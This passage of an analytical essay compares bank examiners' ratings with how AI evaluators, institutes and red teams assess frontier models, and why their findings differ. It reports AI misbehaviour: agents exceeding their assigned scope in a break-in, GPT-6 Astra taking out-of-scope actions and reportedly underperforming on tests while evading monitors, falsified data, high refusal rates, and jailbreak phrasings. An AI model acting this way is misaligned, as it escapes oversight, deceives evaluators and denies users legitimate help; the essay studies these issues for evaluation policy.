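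Lead examiners averaged six examinations each in the data, so some of the measured spread is luck. After correcting for this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that strictness had a standard deviation of 0.135 points across examiners. That is small on a five-point scale, but it matters for banks near the boundary between 2 and 3. In their simulation, a bank that would otherwise receive a 2 could get a different rating because of who examined it, with a 4.2% chance per examination of an unsatisfactory 3 or worse and a 5.0% chance of a 1. If examinations are independent, the bank has about a 35% chance of at least one unsatisfactory rating in ten examinations (1 − 0.958^10).

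The "otherwise" in this calculation means the rating that examiners typically give to banks with similar figures, which is not necessarily the right one. The 4.2% is also rough, because an examiner's past strictness only weakly predicts the next rating. Examiners who had been one point tougher at other banks rated the next bank only 0.19 points worse, partly because averages from a handful of examinations are unreliable.

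Banks that state and federal examiners rate at the same time provide a more direct measure. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025) discusses a later version of the study, with 14,679 examinations, and reports that the two agencies disagreed in 28% of simultaneous ratings, and in 31% on management. In the full sample, 27% of ratings were 1s, 60% were 2s and 10% were 3s. If the simultaneous ratings had the same distribution, the agencies would agree by chance about 44% of the time, and their actual agreement of 72% would give a kappa of about 0.5. The 28% may overstate how often examiners normally disagree. According to CSBS, agencies that examine a bank jointly issue separate ratings only when they cannot agree, which is rare, and the simultaneous ratings may include many of these cases.

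Examiners can also agree on all six components and still give different composite ratings, because no formula combines them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that examiners gave management 49% of the total weight on average, and 56% after the financial crisis. Management's weight was 37% higher in the toughest quarter of ratings than in the most lenient quarter. Yet banks' reported figures explain relatively little of the management rating.

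### Noisier than a formula but more accurate

It is hard to test whether examiners' discretion produces information as well as noise, because a rating can change the outcome it predicts. A bank rated 3 comes under pressure to become safer, and if it then survives, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked. A rating that was one point worse only because the examiner was strict raised a bank's capital ratio by about 1.8 percentage points within a year and reduced its loan growth by almost 10.

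Agarwal and colleagues looked at loans that banks had made before the examination, since a new rating could hardly affect their quality. They compared the share of these loans that was overdue in the quarters before and after the rating. Banks with worse ratings than their figures predicted went on to have more overdue loans. The examiners' ratings predicted this deterioration better than a simple model based only on the figures, although neither predicted it well.

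An examiner's rating can be noisier than a formula's and still be more accurate. Suppose that facts missing from a bank's reported figures shift its true grade with a variance of 0.25. A formula that ignores those facts gives the same answer whoever applies it, with an average squared error of 0.25. An examiner who learns the facts on site, but adds personal error with a variance of 0.10, has an average squared error of only 0.10. Two such examiners would typically differ by about 0.45 of a grade (√0.20), but each would be more accurate on average than the formula. Removing their personal error would make their ratings more accurate still.

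Agarwal and colleagues think that modest limits on discretion could remove some of it. Examiners who departed furthest from the predicted ratings were no better than their colleagues at predicting loan problems. A composite that gave management 29% of the weight instead of 49% predicted loan problems slightly better than the examiners' composites did. The examiners' composites better predicted the next year's rating, but the next examiner may have anchored on the previous rating.

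Repullo thinks the claim about high-discretion examiners needs toning down, because the difference between them and their colleagues was only marginally significant. He also objects that soft information is a noisy signal, so nobody can separate informative variation in ratings from noise. He is right about a single rating, but rotating examiners among banks can reveal an examiner's general strictness, which is level noise. If an examiner is unusually hard on, say, fast-growing banks, that pattern noise stays in the residual, mixed with whatever the examiner learned on site.

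The current version of the paper, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), still finds that discretion adds both noise and information, and that examiners give management nearly half the weight. It adds a harder test, in which machine-learning models made better narrow forecasts than the examiners' ratings did but could not reproduce the ratings. The examiners' advantage over a simple model therefore does not extend to the best available algorithm, at least for well-defined outcomes. This weakens the case for human judgment more in banking than in AI, because such models have to learn from thousands of past cases with known outcomes, which frontier AI does not have.

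Buch (2025), who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank, points out in *Comments on the paper* that all these results are averages over two decades that included both calm periods and crises. She argues that judgment could be most valuable when conditions change and past relationships no longer hold. Frontier AI is in that situation most of the time. But the study does not test whether examiners do better in such periods, and they could do worse.

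### What examiners learn on site

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, take a more favourable view of the same kind of residual. They studied the Federal Reserve's ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, across 25,245 examinations between 2005 and 2023. Their benchmark model explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings.

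The benchmark also includes the company's previous rating, which the public cannot see and which an earlier examiner chose partly by judgment. Some of the 70% to 80% therefore reflects that examiner's discretion, so hard data account for less than the full figure.

If the unexplained part contains real information, it should be larger where examiners can learn more, and Beyhaghi and colleagues found that it was. Ratings from on-site examinations departed from the benchmark by 0.027 grades more than ratings from off-site ones. Ratings by examiners based at least 50 miles from the company were 0.033 grades closer to the benchmark. These effects are small, at 12% and 15% of the average departure. The on-site effect came mostly from privately held companies, which outsiders know least about. Frontier developers also keep much of the relevant evidence confidential, so the on-site result modestly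 supports placing AI examiners inside them.

A larger departure from the benchmark is not always an improvement. Examiners may learn something important from meeting a company's managers, but the managers may also charm or annoy them. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that companies responded to unexpectedly tough ratings by shrinking and holding more capital. This shows that ratings affect what companies do, but not that the ratings are correct. After unexpectedly lenient ratings, the share of bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. If examiners had been lenient because they had learned something reassuring, these companies should have had fewer bad loans, so the result is not evidence that the leniency was well informed. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest that leniency encouraged risk-taking, which is plausible.

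Examiners also became stricter or more lenient together over time. Average ratings were 0.28 grades more lenient than the benchmark during the global financial crisis and 0.08 grades stricter in 2014, after Congress had tightened banking law. They became more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The 0.36-grade swing between the crisis and 2014 is more than twice the standard deviation of strictness among examiners in *Noisy Experts?*, although the two studies use different rating systems. Because examiners share this bias, adding more of them would not correct it.

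Beyhaghi and colleagues describe examiners as lenient in booms and strict after crises, yet the most lenient point in their data falls during a crisis. Perhaps banks' figures collapsed faster than examiners lowered their ratings, so the ratings still looked lenient relative to the benchmark despite many downgrades. That would fit CSBS's recollection that examiners were under pressure to downgrade banks in those years. AI examiners could show similar swings, becoming stricter after a serious incident and relaxing after a few quiet years, so the same rating might mean different things in different years.

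### Foreseeing failure

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that poor CAMELS ratings strongly predicted bank failure within a year. Supervisors also responded as failure approached, more than doubling the frequency and length of their examinations.

This is good evidence that supervisors know which banks are in serious trouble, but weaker evidence that they foresee trouble. Banks often close because supervisors decide to close them, so when examiners give a bank a 5 and its supervisors close it a few months later, the rating has partly predicted the supervisors' own decision. A warning within a year of failure may also come too late to save the bank.

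Examiners warned Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. They gave it a 3 for management, a 2 for every other component and an unsatisfactory composite rating of 3. The table compares the average weight examiners put on each component, as reported in *Noisy Experts?*, with the weights that best predicted a bank's next composite rating.

| Component | Examiners' average weight | Weight that best predicted the next rating | SVB's rating |
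|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 49% | 29% | 3 |
| Asset quality | 15% | 20% | 2 |
| Capital adequacy | 12% | 12% | 2 |
| Earnings | 11% | 13% | 2 |
| Liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, combined | 13% | 26% | 2 for both |
| **Composite for SVB before rounding** | **2.49** | **2.29** | **3 (actual)** |

The average weights put SVB almost exactly on the line between a 2 and a 3. With the 56% weight that examiners gave management after the financial crisis, the composite is 2.56, which rounds to 3. With the predictive weights, which did slightly better at predicting loan problems across thousands of examinations, it rounds to a satisfactory 2, which would have removed the warning about SVB. Bank Director's *Examiners will dial back on management in ratings revamp* reports that some people have a similar worry, that the proposed CAMELS revision would discourage experienced examiners from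 using their judgment.

One case cannot show how much weight to give the management rating. SVB is memorable because it failed, and an examiner who gives many banks a 3 for management will eventually give one to a bank that fails. The examiners were also right about SVB only in a general way. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and it then could not pay all the depositors who rushed to withdraw their money. SVB had a 2 for both sensitivity to market risk and liquidity, the components closest to these problems. Even its composite of 3 is meant for banks that are unlikely to fail.

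The examiners correctly identified poor management, but the rating did not get SVB to fix its problems in time. An examiner could also be right that an AI developer manages risk badly but not know which model will cause harm, or how soon.

### Checking AI ratings without catastrophes

Researchers could find these strengths and weaknesses because they had thousands of bank ratings and plenty of bad loans and failures to compare them with. Suppose AI examiners issue 20 ratings a year, and 1% of the rated companies or models go on to cause a catastrophe. That is one catastrophe every five years on average. Five years without one would show very little, because 100 ratings would have about a 37% chance of being followed by no catastrophes, assuming the outcomes are independent.

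| True chance of a catastrophe per rating | Expected events in 100 ratings | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 3% | 3 | 5% |

A clean record over five years would be some evidence against a rate of 3%, but it would not be enough to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. With 20 ratings a year, even a rate of 0.1% would alarm a society that cared about preventing catastrophes.

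It would take much longer to learn whether the ratings separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose examiners rate half the cases "high" and half "low", and the high group is three times as dangerous, with a 1.5% chance of catastrophe against 0.5% for the low group. Three-quarters of catastrophes would then come from the high group, compared with half if the ratings were unrelated to risk. Telling these apart by conventional statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would take about 23 catastrophes. At one every five years, that is 115 years, and the companies, models and examiners would all have changed long before then.

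The real situation would probably be worse. Developers use similar methods, so one flaw could cause several simultaneous failures that would count as little more than one observation. A bad rating might also lead a developer to add safeguards that prevent the catastrophe, just as a strict bank rating leads a bank to raise capital.

Some methods from the banking research do not depend on catastrophes. For example, an authority could measure AI examiners' strictness by rotating them among developers, but with so few ratings this would be slow. If individual residuals had a standard deviation of 0.5 grades, the average of six would have a standard error of 0.2, larger than the estimated spread in strictness among bank examiners. It would be faster to have two examiners rate the same file independently, because differences between developers would not affect the comparison.

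To check examiners' accuracy, an authority would need outcomes that occur more often than catastrophes. The most obvious ones to use are incidents, such as an agent evading a monitor or using access it should not have. The bank studies similarly used overdue loans as a sign of deeper trouble, but nobody yet knows which incidents point to a coming catastrophe. Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks. A developer with excellent monitoring could report 50 incidents while a careless one reports 5, and an examiner who correctly rated the first developer higher would appear to be wrong. Incidents would be a fairer test if an outside team searched a random sample of every developer's agent transcripts in the same way.

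The bank studies also suggest a way to test a rating against outcomes that the rating can't affect. Agarwal and colleagues used loans that banks had made before the examination. An examiner at an AI developer could predict what a thorough search of the previous quarter's transcripts would find, before anyone ran the search. The developer could not change those transcripts in response to the rating, so the result would reflect only what the examiner had understood.

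Later tests can check an examiner's judgment about what a model can do. If an examiner concludes that a model cannot complete a certain kind of research project, others can retest the model a year later with better tools and more effort. If it then succeeds, the examiner underestimated it. Such checks could be frequent and fairly inexpensive if the developer keeps the model available. They provide little evidence about whether a model would try to cause harm or whether the company's safeguards would stop it. They can also repeat the original mistake, for example if the model recognises both tests and holds back each time. Checking a judgment against a later rating has a similar weakness, because the second examiner has usually seen the first rating.

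Examiners could also forecast events with explicit probabilities and be scored on their accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The events might include a successful break-in at the company, a serious failure of its monitoring or a material correction to its risk report. Five forecasts with each of the 20 yearly ratings would make 100 a year. If a fifth of the forecast events happened, the authority would see 20 events a year instead of one every five years.

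An examiner who knew only the overall rate and answered 20% every time would score 0.16. One who could correctly sort the events into those with a 35% chance and those with a 5% chance would score about 0.14. After 100 forecasts, the difference would be about twice its standard error, so one year could give a first indication of skill. Getting that indication would take longer if the events were closely connected, as several failures at one company might be.

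METR could turn its May 2026 conclusion about large rogue deployments into a forecast of this kind by adding a deadline and a probability. But an examiner who forecasts break-ins and monitoring failures well may still misjudge the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe might require several safeguards to fail together, or a capability that no earlier model had, and a record of ordinary incidents would contain few examples of either.

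## Why institutes, red teams and developers reach different findings

AI evaluators may disagree because they tested different versions of a model, gave it different tools or set it different tasks, whereas bank examiners who disagree have at least looked at the same bank. Evaluators may also agree on every result but disagree about how worried to be.

### What more testing can settle

In July 2026 the UK and US institutes compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with US models running without their usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the US models could do (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An evaluator who tested the public versions of the US models, with safeguards on, would probably have found them less dangerous. Both findings could be right, because the first describes what a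 thief could do with a stolen model and the second describes what a customer can do. Testing both versions would resolve the apparent conflict.

Differences in elicitation are harder to remove. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% or 99.9% on the same benchmark, depending on its harness. With more effort, an evaluator can show that an earlier one underestimated a model, but cannot prove that no better harness exists.

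Evaluators can also disagree by chance. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 1 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had earlier completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These counts alone are almost no evidence of which model is better. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10%. A team making ten attempts will see no successes 35% of the time (0.9^10), so two such teams will reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can complete the attack at all about 45% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). With a hundred attempts each, they would almost never disagree.

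Findings also depend on the choice of tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). On 70 short hacking tasks, it was about level with the best model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the strongest model of its time at cyberattacks. More testing can make both results more precise, but it can't determine which matters more, because that depends on whether the evaluator is worried about criminals who want help with single steps or about a model that carries out a whole attack.

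METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threat scenario, with METR objecting that a model could be dangerous before it fully automates research. Experiments could show how much partial automation speeds up research, but evaluators have to choose their scenarios before designing the experiments.

Evaluators can reach different findings when the wording of a threshold is ambiguous. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty". Another evaluator could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still think a model "replaces" an expert once it can do 80% of the expert's work. Further tests would help only after the two agreed on what "replace" means.

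No test can settle how much risk is acceptable. Two evaluators with different limits may still disagree, however precisely they measure the risk.

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes and similar government bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a joint exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later exercise in which the same group tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

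The participants wanted to align their methods, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The exercises are therefore a poor test of whether institutes would agree if each worked alone. They did reveal disagreement in grading: Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that automated and human graders can reach inconsistent verdicts because they interpret a task and its context differently.

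Two graders can read the same output and disagree about whether it leaks information. Suppose an agent writes a meeting summary that mentions a colleague's salary. One grader calls this a leak, while another points out that the recipient runs the payroll. Running the agent a hundred more times would not settle the disagreement, because it is about who is entitled to see the figure.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a follow-up exercise by Singapore and Korea. They tested whether agents could complete ordinary multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data, even when nobody was trying to trick them. An agent can fail such a test because it doesn't understand who its audience is or how sensitive the data are. The designers can prevent many grading disputes by writing down in advance who may see each piece of data, but this makes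 the test less realistic because real workplaces often leave it unstated.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models for the tests. These models are now far out of date, but the exercise is still informative because OpenAI explained where its own tests had gone wrong.

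One test measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did such things in the past. An automated grader scored the answers. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After checking many of the answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the difference.

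In one case, a landlord who despised elderly and disabled people asked what to tell them without breaking the law. Sonnet 4 flatly refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader marked this as a failure, which OpenAI considered a mistake. The grader tended to make such mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and made them more often with the Claude models.

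OpenAI's main metric also magnified the grader's errors, because it measured resistance to only the most harmful 10% of attempts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts safely and the grader wrongly marks 50 of the answers as completely harmful. The grader is wrong only 5% of the time, but its errors make up half of the worst 100 answers, so the model's score falls from 1 to 0.5.

OpenAI's tests also raised questions about what counts as a good answer. In one, the model had instructions to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model gave plain medical advice instead, which counted as a failure to follow instructions, although OpenAI thought it was the right thing to do. In another, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more false statements. OpenAI thought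 these refusals limited Claude's usefulness, but an evaluator who cared mainly about avoiding false medical or legal advice might prefer them.

The model's settings could change a finding too. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than off, so an evaluator who tested only one setting would have missed the difference.

The exercise produced little open disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models, such as cooperating with users who wanted to cause harm, mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. Neither company could easily have contradicted the other. OpenAI did not attempt an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models much better and had different access to them.

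### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

The clearest public disagreement between a developer and an institute in 2026 concerned DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind the best US models. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and put the gap at about eight months.

CAISI's lower estimate came from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, rather than from a disagreement about the measurements. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check that it was running the model correctly. Epoch AI runs the same kind of check more widely, comparing developers' reported GPQA scores with its own runs. The table compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's figures.

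| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (estimate) | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
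| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |

DeepSeek's claim is right for science and mathematics, but its model was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and the private software benchmark. The overall gap depends on how much weight each subject gets. Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 points in a simple average of the nine scores. Its lead grows to 7.7 points if the scores are first averaged within each of the five subjects, so that the three mathematics tests count as one subject. CAISI used a statistical model that estimates how difficult each task is, but it also gave the five subjects equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable for a general comparison, though an examiner worried about cyberattacks would want to see the hacking score separately.

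CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Developers are also unlikely to have trained on its private tests. The gap is 5 points on the public software benchmark and 16 on the private one, which fits the suspicion that public scores overstate DeepSeek's ability. But the two benchmarks also test different skills, and outsiders cannot rerun the private one to check.

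UK AISI's results for the same model partly support CAISI. They cover only cyber capabilities, and on short tasks the lag was five months instead of eight. But UK AISI, which belongs to another government and used its own tasks, also found a lag well above two months.

Critics have good reason to be wary of how the US government presents this work. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A body overseen by such an official could face political pressure over its findings. The choice of tests can also be political. CAISI gave another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, a "CCP alignment score", but an institute in another country might not treat alignment with the Chinese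 Communist Party as a safety question.

The measurements themselves show less sign of bias. NIST's 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged behind US models. By May 2026, CAISI was reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI could have left that comparison out if it were determined to make US companies look good.

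Another objection is technical and applies to both UK AISI and CAISI. Evaluators give each model a fixed budget of tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes. A model that uses more tokens per step can run out of budget before it reaches the limit of its ability. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average within 100 million tokens, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models. A larger budget might have narrowed the gap. UK AISI acknowledged that it had not tuned its set-up for the open-weight models it tested and had probably underestimated them slightly. But when it raised the budget on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, still matched the same US models as before. This is fairly good evidence that the budget did not distort those comparisons, but it does not cover Kimi K3 or the long network attack.

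The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary in another way, because UK AISI and CAISI estimated the model's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The way the model was hosted limited what they could run. K3 never achieved the most serious type of exploit, which gives an attacker control of the target, while the strongest US models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it concerns only one kind of hacking.

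### Conflicting evidence about GPT-6 Astra

Disagreement between a developer and outside evaluators is harder to interpret when it concerns how a model behaves. OpenAI's agents went far beyond their assigned task in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model would exceed its assigned scope when a task was difficult or impossible. It reported a rate of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

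According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, UK AISI found that Astra took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, even when the instructions made the scope explicit. Some of these were simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Apollo Research had mixed findings, including that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol.

These results are compatible, because a model can behave perfectly in one set of situations and badly in another. But a reader who saw only the 0.0% would have been misled. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, OpenAI revised it to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The link to training matters because a model that has practised on similar situations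 may pass the test without behaving well elsewhere. Even without that problem, no failures in 300 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1% (3/300).

People who accept the same results can also draw opposite conclusions from them. A reviewer on LessWrong argued that several of the inferences OpenAI drew from its tests were unjustified, and that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour might be a warning sign. Futurum reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests while evading monitors built to catch it. Good behaviour could therefore mean that a model has better goals, or that it has become better at recognising tests. Repeating the same tests would not show which explanation is right. Evaluators would need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as records of its ordinary work.

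### Why open conflicts are rare

Evaluators seldom publish contradictory findings like these about the same version of a model on the same question, and they often agree. For example, Anthropic reported that METR's external tests were consistent with its own assessment of automated R&D for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

"Consistent with" is a weak form of agreement, because a test that cannot distinguish low risk from moderate risk will give results consistent with both. The phrase could also have hidden METR's view in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

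Evaluators also rarely contradict each other because they specialise in different risks, such as hacking, scheming and biology. Institutes usually don't give a model an overall rating that could conflict with another evaluator's. Disputes may also be settled in private. The public would not have learned of the one over Anthropic's miscounted staff survey if METR had published only its updated review.

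Outsiders also usually can't find a hidden disagreement by reading a developer's report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews how transparent and verifiable such reports are, but its reviewers did not test the models. The lack of public disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that evaluators agree.

### Estimating the flaws that red teams miss

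A red team tries to make a model fail, and different teams find different failures because they search in different places. In one test from OpenAI's exercise with Anthropic, for example, OpenAI took conversations that human red-teamers had used to make OpenAI's models break their instructions and replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, but the red-teamers had adapted the attacks to OpenAI's models, so the test could reveal only weaknesses that Claude shared with those models.

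In the jailbreak test, Claude was most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past, while o3 mostly resisted these requests and was more vulnerable to encoded ones. A team that used only encoded requests would have missed Claude's main weakness.

When two teams have searched the same model, the overlap between their findings can show how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 5 of these are the same. The second team has found 5 of the 20 flaws that the first team discovered, or a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 60. As a formula:

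N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number both found. Together the teams found 30 different flaws (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is rough. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 55, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches about 83 and, at the lower end, includes the possibility that the teams have found everything.

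The formula assumes that both teams face the same flaws, that they search independently, that each team is equally likely to find any flaw, and that they can tell when they have found the same one. The third assumption is the least realistic, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws and 200 obscure ones. Each team finds half of the easy flaws, and 5 of these are found by both. The first team also finds 10 obscure flaws and the second finds 5, probably with no overlap because there are so many. The teams have again found 20 and 15 flaws, with 5 in common, so the formula still gives 60, although the model has 220.

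When teams share methods or read each other's reports, their findings overlap more, which lowers the estimate and makes the same error worse. Specialisation reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. If one team attacks the model through conversation and the other through its coding tools, they may find only one flaw in common. The formula then gives 300, even if each team has found almost everything in its own area. The estimate will also be too high if the developer fixes the flaws the first team found before the second team starts, since the second team can no longer find them.

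Teams may also differ on what counts as one flaw. If rephrasing requests as questions about history gets a model to answer on 40 forbidden topics, a developer might count one flaw and a red team 40. If the teams count each topic separately, they may find few exact matches between their findings and conclude that many more flaws remain.

An examiner could still use the method as a warning. If two independent teams find 35 flaws between them, with hardly any in common, the developer should not claim that the search is nearly complete. A large overlap is not strong evidence that it is, because the teams may have found the same easy flaws. The count also doesn't measure severity, so one remaining flaw could matter more than all those found.

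### Causal models, forecasts and facts

Experts who agree about a model's flaws can still disagree about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025) looks for the source of such disagreements in Lex Fridman Podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. DeepSeek and Claude models separately broke the guests' arguments into premises, and GPT-4.1 combined the results.

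On existential risk, the guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from other speakers and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions could not both be true. They used the language models to look for root disagreements in each pair, those that would remain even if the speakers resolved all their others. The table compares these root disagreements with how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments.

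| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is desirable) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causal claims and forecasts together accounted for almost two-thirds of the root disagreements. Facts were the most common type of premise, but the speakers disagreed about them only about half as often as their share of the premises would suggest. Definitions accounted for the rest.

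The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about future AI in ways that a better benchmark score for today's models would not settle. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and thinks an existential failure allows no second chance.

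Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful about such disputes, because research can narrow causal disagreements and people can update their forecasts as evidence arrives. But the decisive evidence may come too late, since nobody can safely test whether a catastrophic failure is recoverable. Koçak and colleagues themselves cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little convergence. Evaluators could make more progress on smaller causal questions, such as whether a monitor that catches planted attacks also catches real ones.

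The study probably understates how much values matter to examiners. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them and may have missed some. All the pairs came from fewer than 200 conclusions, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of evaluators. Most importantly, the guests did not have to decide anything. Someone deciding whether to approve or delay a model must say how much risk is acceptable, and a disagreement about values that never came up in an interview could then become the main one.

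### Who decides when evaluators disagree

The developer usually hears of a disagreement first and may be able to redact some of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's work. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI ran it on rented cloud computers and could publish its results without DeepSeek's cooperation.

Publishing a finding does not give an evaluator any say in what happens next. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot could still decide whether to release the weights.

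If an authority did have to decide, it would need a way to combine conflicting findings. It could average them, but the result can depend on the type of average. Suppose three evaluators put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 1%, 2% and 30%. The mean is 11% and the median is 2%. Averaging the odds geometrically, as some forecasters do, gives about 4%. If the rule requires stronger safeguards above 5%, only the mean would trigger them.

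Averaging also makes little sense when the evaluators have different evidence. If the third evaluator has seen the model complete most of a dangerous task, the other two should raise their estimates. Likewise, averaging Astra's scores of 63% and 99.9% would give a meaningless 81%. The highest valid score is the best guide to what a model can do, because one genuine success outweighs other people's failures to elicit the capability. Averaging is better suited to reducing noise among evaluators who have the same evidence.

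The authority could instead defer to the most cautious evaluator. Suppose each evaluator misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, three evaluators will all miss a dangerous model only 2.7% of the time, but at least one will object to a safe model 14% of the time. With ten evaluators, the false alarm rate rises to 40%. Developers would then have a reason to invite fewer evaluators and to avoid the strict ones. Deferring to the most cautious evaluator is easiest to defend when a mistake is irreversible, as with the release of open weights, and harder to defend when the developer can withdraw or restrict the model the next day.

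Publishing the dissent preserves information that averaging would lose. US bank agencies already issue separate, confidential ratings when they disagree after a joint examination. A published dissent would be most useful if it explained the cause of the disagreement. If one evaluator used a better harness, the others can rerun their tests with it, perhaps within days. If the evaluators disagree about whether a 10% risk is acceptable, whoever has the authority to set that limit should decide. Someone would still have to make the decision, and in the meantime the developer could quote whichever finding it preferred.

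## How examiners lose independence

A developer can try to influence an evaluator's finding before the evaluator reaches it. The company may pay the evaluator, decide what evidence the evaluator sees, or offer the evaluator's staff jobs later. Any of these can lead to capture without a bribe or even a conscious decision. A finding that a company's monitoring is adequate reads the same whether the evidence supports it or the evaluator wants to stay on good terms with the company.

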